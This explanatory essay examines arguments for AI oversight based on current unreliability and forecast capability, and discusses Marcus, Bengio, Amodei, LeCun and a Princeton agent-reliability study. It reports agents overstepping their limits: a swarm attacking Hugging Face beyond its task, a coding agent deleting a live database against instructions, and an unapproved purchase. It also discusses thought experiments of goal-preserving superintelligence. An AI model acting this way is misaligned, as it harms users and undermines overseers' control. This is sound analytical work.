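# Arguing for AI oversight from present unreliability and from forecasts of future capability

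## What does it mean to argue for AI oversight from both present errors and future power?

AI oversight is any arrangement that lets people check, limit, correct or stop an artificial intelligence system. A lawyer who reads a chatbot's draft before filing it exercises oversight, and so does a legislature that regulates the company that makes the chatbot. Most of the current dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many now also work as "agents", which take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

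People who want more AI oversight tend to give two reasons, often together: current systems make too many mistakes to work unsupervised, and later systems may be powerful enough to do enormous damage. These reasons seem to conflict, since a program that makes up its references does not seem capable of threatening civilisation. Whether they do conflict depends largely on what "mistakes" and "powerful" mean.

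### Capability, reliability and the two grounds

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it does it. A learner driver who has parallel parked once on an empty street has the capability. A reliable driver succeeds on every attempt, even in the rain with a bus waiting, and knows beforehand which spaces are too tight. Oversight is like the instructor's extra brake pedal, which lets someone other than the driver stop the car.

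An agent's chance of succeeding at least once can be much higher than its chance of succeeding every time. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%, while the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. A programmer who can test five answers and discard the bad ones has close to a 99.8% chance of getting one that works. With the same agent, a clinic that acts on every answer for five patients in a row has about a 17% chance of getting all five right.

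An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. An agent that always solves seven tasks in ten and never solves the other three scores 70%. Extra attempts don't help, but a user who learns which three to avoid can depend on it for the rest. The definition of reliability should therefore include predictability.

Capability is also easier to prove than to rule out. One success shows that a model has an ability, while repeated failures may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability such as hacking may well succeed in a slightly different setting or after some further improvement.

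The "present ground" for oversight is the claim that people should oversee current AI systems because those systems fail too often or too unpredictably for their uses. City officials reason this way when they send inspectors to a restaurant whose customers keep falling ill. The "forecast ground" is the claim that oversight should exist because later systems may be able to cause very large harm. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* compares this to flood insurance, which people buy without knowing whether a flood will come, because waiting for proof costs more. The comparison makes the forecast ground look slightly stronger than it is, since insurers price floods from long records and nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes.

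A "dual argument" for AI oversight is based on both AI's present errors and its possible future power. People who make dual arguments can weight these two grounds very differently, and the way they combine them can commit them to quite different things.

### How writers join the two grounds

Gary Marcus's *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, from March 2023, is a plain example of this argument. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. For the near term, he put aside the danger of superintelligent machines and described "MAI risk" (for "Mediocre AI"), the risk from unreliable but widely used software with growing access to the outside world. His example was Adept.AI, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool. He argued that a single idiot with the nuclear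 codes could in principle destroy the world, because harm depends less on intelligence than on power, and power often comes down to access.

This is an argument from the present, but not only from present errors. Much of the post concerns criminals, and it draws on a Europol report about fraud and terrorism. A phishing email written by a model does damage because the model writes well. In those passages, Marcus worries much more about what current models can do than about their errors.

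Marcus thought that LLMs were an "off-ramp" on the road to general AI, so he could not forecast danger simply by extrapolating from the models of 2023. He treated them as a "dress rehearsal", arguing that people had few means of controlling the models they already had, that later technology might be even harder to control, and that society should start asking what it would do about that. He gave no odds, and said that a 1% figure he had floated was only a thought experiment. He also refused to rank the worries about present errors and future power, pointing out that doctors treat sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. In May 2023 he testified to the US Senate and listed "inherent unreliability" among the reasons to regulate.

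Bengio and colleagues argue almost entirely from future capability. In their May 2024 article in *Science*, the 25 researchers concede that current systems "still lack important capabilities" and that nobody knows how long it will take to develop them. But they report that investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these rates mean that the effective resources behind a leading model grow about tenfold a year. Growth in inputs does not determine what the resulting systems will be able to do, and the researchers claim only that people must take seriously the possibility of highly powerful general systems within this decade or the next. They argue that this possibility justifies acting now because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing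 too early. Because the timing is uncertain, one of their main proposals is a set of rules that take effect only when systems reach stated levels of capability.

The article briefly discusses present harms such as misinformation and algorithmic discrimination. It argues that governments need not choose between dealing with these and preparing for worse, because the causes and remedies often overlap. Elsewhere, it relies more heavily on unreliability as a reason to fear stronger systems. AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations, and while some aspects of this improve as models grow, others do not or even get worse. Competition may also push companies and armies to cut back on human checks. The danger the article describes is therefore partly that capable systems will still be unreliable, with fewer people watching them. Bengio has since hardened his position. In a November 2026 CBS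 News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) connects the two grounds for oversight more closely than either earlier work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the essay on 12 September 2026. He describes two developments that changed his mind about the pace of AI. The first was that, since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that in July, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that had no part in their task.

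The agents in the July incident showed some misalignment, meaning a gap between what people wanted from them and what they pursued, but they did little economic damage because their capabilities were limited. The inference is that more capable agents with roughly the same misalignment could do catastrophic damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unusually for this debate, his forecast has a date, but it concerns only what a swarm *could* do, so it would not be refuted if 2027 passed without such an attack.

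The argument depends on the assumption that behaviour will not improve as capability rises. Amodei supports this assumption by pointing to similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including his own. In a later passage, quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he adds that researchers "still only understand a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models". Both points are reasons to doubt that the problem will fix itself, but they don't rule out that a year of ordinary engineering could fix a good part of it.

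His remedy is what he calls pacing, and he distinguishes it from a halt. It has three parts, which he says need not come in strict order:

- Outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company with the access of an employee, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), this might require the US government to waive antitrust rules.
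- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In a passage reproduced in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that laws take time and AI is moving quickly, so voluntary standards would run alongside legislation.

Amodei's evidence also doesn't quite fit the everyday sense of "error". In the July attack, the agents competently did something outside their task, which is a different kind of failure from getting a date wrong. The attack still counts as a failure of reliability as defined above, because reliability includes predictability, but a rule aimed at wrong answers would not cover it.

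### The opposite inference

Yann LeCun concluded from much the same limitations in 2023 that regulation should wait. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, was then chief AI scientist at Meta. Fortune (2023) reported that in June he compared talk of AI safety to asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented. In October he told the *Financial Times* that AI models did not understand how the world works and could neither plan nor really reason. He said the time to worry about existential risk would come once someone had a system that could rival a cat at learning, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*. He called regulating research and development before then "incredibly counterproductive", a remark also quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, and accused those who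 wanted it of seeking to capture the regulators.

The turbojet comparison contains a good argument. Engineers write safety rules for particular designs, and if dangerous AI needs conceptual breakthroughs that nobody has made, rules written now probably won't fit it. Early rules also impose a burden, which LeCun thinks falls on the competitors of the largest companies.

LeCun's argument does not answer the case for oversight based on present errors, however. Gizmodo objected at the time that he had passed over bias and disinformation, and recalled Galactica, a research assistant that Meta built under him and withdrew in November 2022 after scientists found it miscited papers and invented journals. LeCun took weakness as a sign that a system could not do much harm, but the case from present errors treats some weaknesses, such as Galactica's, as the harm. Marcus shared LeCun's technical premise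 and credited him by name for the "off-ramp" view, but they disagreed about what makes a system dangerous. Marcus thought it was access, while LeCun thought it was intelligence.

In autumn 2023, LeCun opposed regulating research and development, but he did not reject every rule. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that even the most powerful systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence", and he welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements, safety mitigations and standards for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points).

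His 2023 view now has partial support from Amodei, who writes that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to act coherently as agents. Studying their alignment, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, so extra time would have taught researchers little. But Amodei does not say that regulation was premature, and he cites his own Senate testimony from July 2023 as advocacy for it.

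LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, and he has kept his conclusion but changed some of his reasoning for it. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that LLMs are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the July agents had done exactly what their operators asked, and he blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

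That is a large exception, because breaking into computers is software work. The aircraft comparison has also changed. In 2023 jets were an example of a technology too far off to make safe, but in Seoul LeCun said that AI development is safer than building jets *if* developers set proper safety standards. Together with his diagnosis of the July attack, this amounts to a case for better containment, which is a kind of oversight. He and Amodei now disagree mainly about the forecast and about whether containment is an ordinary engineering problem.

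They also disagree about motive. On 22 November LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating dangers so that governments would outlaw open models, which anyone can download and run. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports the accusation alongside Amodei's statement that Anthropic has never advocated such a ban. A column in TimesLIVE (2026) observes that almost everyone who tells the public how frightened to be also gains from the fear. That is true, but people can also profit from reassuring the public, and LeCun is promoting a rival to the LLM. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at a French public research institute, has a less obvious financial stake, and he told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that he too regards "superintelligence" as a science-fiction term.

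### What a dual argument has to answer

The obvious objection to combining these arguments is that they seem inconsistent. If a system fails too often for routine work, why expect it or its successor to manage something as hard as seizing the internet? Marcus avoids this objection by tying his forecast to a different technology, but LLM errors are then weak evidence about the machines he fears. Amodei instead expects capability to rise while misalignment persists, and he has to defend the claim that the two will occur together.

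The two arguments need separate evidence. The argument from present errors depends on failure rates in actual use. The argument from future power needs a trend in capability, a reason to expect the trend to continue, and a believable route from capability to harm. An incident like the one in July can be evidence for both, but a case for oversight that counts it twice has less support than it seems to have.

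Frequent errors are a reason to require testing and human review and to limit where people may use a product, though the case for some of these rules would presumably weaken as the product improved. A forecast of dangerous capability is a reason for rules that grow stricter as systems get better. Anyone who makes both arguments therefore has to say which one supports each rule, and what evidence would persuade them to drop that rule.

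## Do the two grounds contradict each other?

Two claims contradict each other only if they can't both be true. Aristotle held in the *Metaphysics* that the same attribute cannot both belong and not belong to the same subject "at the same time" and "in the same respect". A saucepan can be hot at noon and cold by midnight, or hot at the base and cool at the handle, without contradiction. Short versions of the dual argument, such as "AI is too stupid to trust and clever enough to end civilisation", sound contradictory largely because they leave out when and in what respect each claim applies.

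### The argument with its dates filled in

In the version of the dual argument below, each factual claim has a date and a task. The tasks and the year 2032 are only examples.

1. In 2026, AI systems fail at task A (citing real court cases in a legal brief, say) too often for people to rely on them unsupervised.
2. People should oversee any use of a system that fails too often for that use.
3. So people should oversee AI systems that do task A in 2026.
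4. By 2032, AI systems may be able to do B (breaking into thousands of computer networks without human help, say).
5. People should prepare oversight in advance for systems that may be able to do harm on the scale of B.
6. So people should prepare oversight now for systems that may be able to do B by 2032.

Claims 2 and 5 are judgements about what people ought to do, and a reader can reject either without finding an inconsistency. Any contradiction would have to be between claims 1 and 4, but these concern different dates, tasks and systems, since the systems of 2032 will not be those of 2026. They also differ in strength, because claim 1 is about how often systems fail and claim 4 is only about what a system might manage.

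A contradiction appears only when someone claims that a system is and isn't reliable enough for the same task, on the same date, by the same standard. If both claims concern 2026, a model can still invent a court case and find a security flaw in software. If both concern court cases, systems may fail now and succeed by 2032. Even with one task and one date, an agent that succeeds in 70% of its attempts can do the task but still fails too often for a court.

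People who find the argument inconsistent usually add two premises to it: that no system can do B while it still fails at A, and that systems will still fail at A in 2032. Together, these do rule out claim 4. But the first may not hold for machines, whose skills can be much more uneven than people's. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) points out that programs such as AlphaGo already play board games at a superintelligent level, while a chess program has no information about what the pieces look like. The premise seems natural because skills tend to go together in people, and a clerk who can't copy out an address probably couldn't plan a bank robbery.

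Amodei has to reject the link between A and B. Marcus expects a different technology, so he can instead doubt that today's errors will last.

### When both claims are about the present

Someone who makes both claims about the same year can't reconcile them by pointing to different dates. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, make roughly this pair of claims in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, arguing that current AI doesn't work and is already doing great harm. They don't use both grounds for oversight, because they reject forecasts of AI catastrophe along with the industry's promises. Their book is still a hard test for anyone who calls AI both ineffective and dangerous.

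A 2026 essay in The Philosophical Salon, an online magazine, argues that the book fails this test. Bender and Hanna call language models "inherently unreliable" and say that AI is no help to most people on earth. Bender went further in a 2024 lecture, saying that a model's correct answers are pure chance, so one might as well consult a Magic 8 Ball. Yet the book documents British authors, translators and illustrators who lost work to generative AI, film studios that replaced concept artists with the image generator Midjourney, and newsrooms that sacked editors and filled pages with synthetic text. The essay concludes that the claims about unreliability and job loss "require incompatible premises" and that Bender and Hanna switch between them as convenient.

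*"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of the book, raises the same objection: "If AI produces useless slop, then how is it replacing writers?" The reviewer also finds it curious that Bender and Hanna expect AI to replace jobs without making work more productive.

Employers can buy tools that work badly, because the person who chooses a tool often isn't the person who has to put up with it. A company that replaces its receptionists with a bad phone menu saves their wages, while callers lose time. The receptionists lose their jobs because the menu is cheap, and overall productivity may well fall. The position that puzzled the reviewer is therefore coherent. The essayist partly concedes this by writing that the technology need only work well enough "in the eyes of those who commission the work".

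In *The Case Against AI* (Wright, Hanna and Bender, 2026), a podcast episode recorded in January, Bender's own short version is that AI won't take your job but will make it worse. This could be true of even less capable technology, because a tool can make a job worse if a manager insists on it and the staff have to fix its output.

One of the essayist's own examples supports this reply. The magazine *Clarkesworld* had to suspend submissions when ChatGPT-generated stories swamped it. The essayist argues that if AI output were truly garbage, "literally nobody would want it". But these stories could do damage even if nobody at *Clarkesworld* wanted them, because they cost almost nothing to produce and editors had to deal with them.

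The reply is weaker where buyers see the output and bear the consequences of its faults. A film studio looks at every picture it commissions, and its directors would presumably notice if the pictures were useless. The reply also doesn't explain voluntary use very well. The essayist cites a 2025 report by UpGuard, a security company, in which over 80% of workers said they used AI tools that their employer had not authorised, about half of them regularly. A survey of what people use can't show that their work improved, but this much voluntary use would be hard to explain if the tools were useless to everyone.

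The essayist's best point is that the tools are useful to people who regularly pick out the good output, discard the bad and correct the rest. Bender's comparison with the Magic 8 Ball fails here, because nobody could get a decent translation by shaking the ball repeatedly and throwing away the bad answers. Selection works only when good answers turn up often enough to be worth looking for. But the need to select is also evidence of unreliability, and a user who checks and corrects every answer is already exercising oversight.

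The essayist also warns of "AI washing", in which employers blame AI for layoffs they wanted for other reasons. Such layoffs are not evidence that the tools work or that the tools did the harm, so counting lost jobs cannot settle the dispute alone.

So the charge of contradiction holds against the claim that AI is useless, but not against the claim that it is unreliable. Masley (2025), in *AI can be bad without being useless*, makes a related distinction between what is useful to somebody and what is good overall. He would prefer a world without nuclear weapons, but he thinks it ridiculous to call them useless to the countries that have them. He also sketches a critic of chatbots whom he considers perfectly rational. This critic says that chatbots often give false information but ordinary people trust them anyway, so the public ends up worse informed than before. The harm in this sketch requires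 chatbots to be both useful and unreliable, since people would soon stop using a chatbot that was never useful and wouldn't be misled by one that was never wrong.

### An able machine that lacks common sense

Both claims can also concern the same future machine. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Yampolskiy (2012) named the resulting puzzle after the "singularity", the moment when machines start to design ever more intelligent successors. He summed up the puzzle this way: "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense."

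His example is a superintelligent machine that scientists order to "make all people happy". Any human would understand this as a request for things such as health, wealth and loving relationships. The machine might instead kill everyone, since a world without people contains no unhappy ones. It might also lobotomise everyone, surgically fix permanent smiles on their faces, or give them a daily cocktail of drugs. It would choose whichever method took the least time or the fewest resources. Yampolskiy writes that such a machine clearly lacks common sense, yet it is supposed to be far more intelligent than people.

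Yampolskiy mentions the reply that a superintelligent machine must, by definition, have at least as much common sense as an average person and will act accordingly. He classes this reply as a way of denying that the problem exists. A machine could have common sense and not act on it, just as a con man understands what his victim wants and cheats him anyway. It could predict that people would hate compulsory surgery and still operate on them, if its goal was to increase the number of smiling faces and gave no weight to their objections. Calling such a machine "dumb" confuses a fault in its goal with a lack of ability, when its ability could be as great as anyone fears.

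The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalizes this separation in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon argue that writers on AI risk can rely on this thesis only by using "intelligence" in two senses, which would make the writers' argument invalid. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

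Müller and Cannon also don't think that using a single sense of "intelligence" would repair the argument. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to as well, and might well drop a monstrous goal. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is to have a nice time, and lose on purpose. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never revise its goal, but it's unclear how such a machine would become a threat to humanity. A chess program deals only with moves on the board. To realise that it needs electricity, or that its opponent would be easier to beat if dead, it would have to reason about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of that wouldn't also question whether winning at chess matters. They consider any line between the two kinds of thought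 arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the line isn't arbitrary. He imagines a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and supposes that something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by the standard of its present one, so it works out whether changing its goal would lead to more paperclips. Usually it wouldn't, so the machine keeps its goal. On this account, the machine can reflect on its goals as well as any philosopher and still not change them. Häggström allows exceptions. If a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine gave up its goal, and promised to make a huge number of paperclips if it did, then giving up the goal would lead to more paperclips than keeping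 it.

Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent machine may be less able to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "bad" just means "fewer wins at Go", a machine whose only goal is to win at Go will correctly conclude that killing everyone isn't bad unless doing so makes it lose a game. But if there are moral truths that hold whatever an agent wants, a very intelligent machine might discover them. Häggström leaves that question open.

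His reply seems to remove the contradiction, at least for machines that pursue a fixed goal, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk treat the possibility of hostile aims as something stronger, and so exaggerate the danger.

Distinguishing aims from ability also does little to connect today's ordinary mistakes with the forecast, because weak ability is enough to explain why a chatbot invents a court case. The July attack on Hugging Face is closer to Yampolskiy's worry, because the problem was what the agents pursued.

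### When one claim makes the other less likely

Claims can be consistent and still count against each other. A man of ninety could have run a marathon this morning, but learning his age makes it less likely that he did. Today's errors may bear on the forecast of powerful AI in the same way. Bayes' rule shows how much difference they should make:

P(powerful AI | errors) = P(errors | powerful AI) × P(powerful AI) ÷ P(errors)

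The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that powerful AI is coming by 2032, and that errors like today's would appear with probability 0.6 if it is coming and 0.9 if it isn't. The overall probability of seeing the errors is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.75. Seeing them lowers the probability of powerful AI by 2032 from 0.5 to (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ 0.75, or 0.4.

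Suppose powerful AI is coming in fifty of a hundred possible worlds, and today's kinds of errors appear in thirty of those fifty and in forty-five of the rest. Seventy-five worlds then show the same errors as ours, and powerful AI is coming in thirty of them.

With these numbers, the errors count against the forecast, but a 40% chance of systems that could do enormous harm would still justify a good deal of preparation. To bring the probability down from 0.5 to 0.05, the errors would have to be nineteen times as likely in a world without powerful AI on the way as in a world with it. We would need evidence, beyond this arithmetic, to tell whether real errors favour either possibility at all.

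It's also easy to apply the rule too often. Ten separate updates of this size would bring the probability below 2%. But ten invented court cases that come from the same weakness in the same model are close to one piece of evidence, so a sceptic who lowers the forecast after each headline counts that weakness many times.

### Policies that need one ground and policies that need both

How this tension affects the case for oversight depends on the policy. A duty to report serious AI incidents could be worthwhile if current systems are too unreliable *or* if later ones will be dangerous. A rule that delayed more powerful models until developers had fixed today's failures would make sense only if both grounds held, because it would achieve little if today's failures were trivial or no powerful models were coming.

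Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the present ground holds with probability 0.8 and the forecast ground with probability 0.4. The chance that at least one holds, and the chance that both do, depend on how far they overlap:

| How the grounds overlap | At least one holds | Both hold |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Independently | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| As much as possible | 0.80 | 0.40 |

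If the grounds are independent, both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so at least one holds with probability 0.88. Both hold with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The probability that both hold can't be below 0.2, because 0.8 and 0.4 add up to 1.2 and no probability can exceed 1. The two figures in every row add up to 1.2, so a change in overlap that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Tension between the grounds therefore makes adequate support more likely for a policy that needs only one of them and less likely for a policy that needs both.

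If present unreliability and future capability each make the other less likely, then someone who is unsure about both has more reason to support a policy that either would justify, because when one ground fails, the other is more likely to hold. This is a slightly odd result for critics of the dual argument. It can also seem that no evidence could count against such a policy, but that is a separate objection.

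The smallest possible overlap is an extreme case, however, because it means that dangerous later systems would be certain if today's systems turned out to be reliable enough, and hardly anyone believes that. With milder tension, the chance that at least one ground holds would be between 0.88 and 1. The comparison also keeps the probabilities fixed at 0.8 and 0.4, so anyone who thinks that today's errors make powerful AI less likely would need to lower the forecast figure before using the table.

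The grounds may also support each other. If Bengio and Amodei are right that more capable systems will still misbehave, the conditions that make current systems untrustworthy will also help make later ones dangerous, and the true figures lie towards the bottom row. A policy that needs both grounds is then more promising. But the two grounds are also more likely to fail together, so the second offers less protection if the first is wrong.

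### When a majority wants oversight but rejects each reason for it

People often direct accusations of inconsistency at a group, for example by saying that "the critics" call AI useless and also predict that it will take over the world. Different critics may be making these two claims. A group can reach conclusions that don't follow from its stated reasons even when every member is consistent.

The three members of a hypothetical committee agree that either ground alone would justify oversight. Ana thinks current systems fail too often but doubts that powerful ones are coming. Ben expects powerful systems but doesn't think current ones fail too often. Chloe accepts neither ground.

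| | Present ground? | Forecast ground? | Oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

If the committee votes directly on oversight, the proposal passes by two to one. If the chair instead takes a vote on each ground and derives the decision from the results, each ground loses by two to one and oversight fails. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, describes this pattern among three employees who must decide whether to introduce a clocking-in system. One thinks it would raise productivity, another thinks it would reassure everyone that their colleagues were doing their share of the work, and the third thinks neither.

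Pettit calls it a dilemma because both ways of voting have a drawback. A group that votes on the conclusion may adopt a policy that its collective views don't support, while a group that votes on the reasons may reject a policy that most of its members want. Where possible, Pettit prefers to hold the group as a whole to its reasons.

The other side has a good case. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List 2006) describes a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat, some because of its beauty, some for religious reasons and some because it attracts tourists. They vote down every proposed statement of why they should protect it. On what List calls the minimal liberal account, they can protect the habitat and keep their reasons private, since a vote on the reasons might fail or offend people who would otherwise agree.

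List also works out when such splits are likely. Suppose each person in a large group accepts each of two grounds with the same probability, and all these judgements are independent. If that probability is between about 0.29 and 0.5, a split becomes almost certain as the group grows. At 0.4, a person rejects both grounds with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so about 64% of the group supports the policy while only 40% accepts each ground. Support would rise to 80% if nobody accepted both grounds, and it would fall to 40%, removing the dilemma, if the same people accepted both.

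No voting system removes the problem entirely. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) discusses their earlier proof that no procedure for combining people's judgements on connected questions can always give a consistent result while meeting a few modest conditions. One condition is that the procedure treats everyone equally, and another is that it works for any combination of consistent views people hold.

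The difficulty for AI oversight comes when the committee has to draft a rule. Ana wants lawyers to check every citation a chatbot produces. Ben wants a rule that takes effect once a system can break into computer networks by itself. If the committee votes on these proposals separately, and each member supports only what their own ground justifies, both proposals lose two to one. Ana and Ben can still pass a bill that contains both, but each has to vote for a rule they consider unnecessary.

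## How unreliable are current AI systems, and is that changing?

Ana's rule that lawyers check every citation is worth the time it takes only if chatbots still invent citations fairly often. AI has no single error rate, because the rate depends on the task and on what the testers count as an error. But researchers who put successive models through the same tests have found that, since 2024, AI agents have become much better at completing tasks and better at obeying rules. They found little progress in how well agents get the same result twice or tell users which answers are wrong.

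The main evidence comes from a Princeton University paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which opens with agents that seemed capable in testing and then failed their users. In July 2025 a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted an entire live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A *Washington Post* columnist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on a grocery order without his approval. In New York, ten journalists asked the city's chatbot for businesses the same question and got different wrong answers. In an average success rate, each of these failures counts as one failed task, just as a badly formatted table would.

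### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their idea of reliability from industries that have long had to certify dangerous machinery, such as aviation, nuclear power and railways. They divide it into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether it copes when something incidental changes, such as the wording of a request, the format of a date or a tool that stops responding.
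- Predictability is whether its stated confidence tells the user when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is whether it stays within its rules, and how much damage it does when it doesn't.

The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. They use "safety" only for mistakes in ordinary work, not for misuse by criminals or an agent with hostile aims.

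Each dimension has several measurements, twelve in all. The one that best separates reliability from capability is outcome consistency, which shows whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at one task. The variance of its results, a standard measure of spread, is p(1 − p). This is largest when the agent succeeds half the time, and its value is then ¼. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score for the task:

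1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The agent's overall score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is its success rate on each task. A task it completes nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one it completes half the time scores 0. A task it always fails scores 1, the same as one it always completes, because in both cases the user knows what to expect.

The score can therefore distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. If two agents each complete 60% of their tasks, an agent that always completes the same tasks scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of completing each task scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04.

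An earlier version of the study used the wrong formula for outcome consistency, so the scores in the original preprint are too low. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the current scores, the old formula gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all end the same way. A task on which an agent succeeded four times out of five therefore scored zero, as if the results were coin tosses. Such a task now scores 0.36.

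The researchers ran each task only five times. An agent with an exactly even chance of success at every task should score 0, but luck will often give it the same result in four or five of the five runs, so its average score would be about 0.2. The corrected score is therefore slightly too high for erratic agents.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The current version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. The study also uses 26 tasks from τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which simulates airline customer service. The agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. Each model attempted every task five times, for a total of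 825 attempts at GAIA and 130 at τ-bench.

The researchers then varied the tests in realistic ways. They reworded each instruction five times, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the names and formats of data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. An older model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious its errors were.

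Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The table below gives the lowest and highest scores on Princeton's tracker, where 1 is perfect, and the trend Rabanser and colleagues describe.

| Measurement | Range across 15 agents | Trend in newer models |
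|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 | Little gain |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 | Most near the maximum |
| Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 | Modest gain, varies by model |
| Confidence matches the average success rate | 0.36–0.93 | Clear gain |
| Confidence is higher for successes than for failures | 0.54–0.75 | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
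| Tasks completed without breaking a rule | 0.67–0.99 | Clear gain |

How small the overall gain in reliability looks depends partly on how it is measured. The least reliable agent on the tracker completes 16.7% of tasks and has an overall reliability score of 0.69, while the most reliable completes 74.6% and scores 0.87. The more reliable agent is about 58% closer to a perfect reliability score and about 70% closer to completing every task, a narrower gap than the one between the raw increases. This compares two agents and doesn't show a trend over time, but it is a reason to treat "reliability lags capability" as a claim about particular measurements.

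The claim holds up fairly well on some measurements, including outcome consistency. The weakest agent, with 16.7% accuracy, still scores 0.80 because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. The four most accurate agents score higher than the rest, between 0.81 and 0.87, but an agent that succeeds at most tasks has fewer left on which its results can vary. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so don't always use the same one. Agents also tend to take the same kinds of action in a different order. For a shop, it matters whether the agent charges the customer's card before or after it checks that the goods are in stock, especially if something interrupts it halfway.

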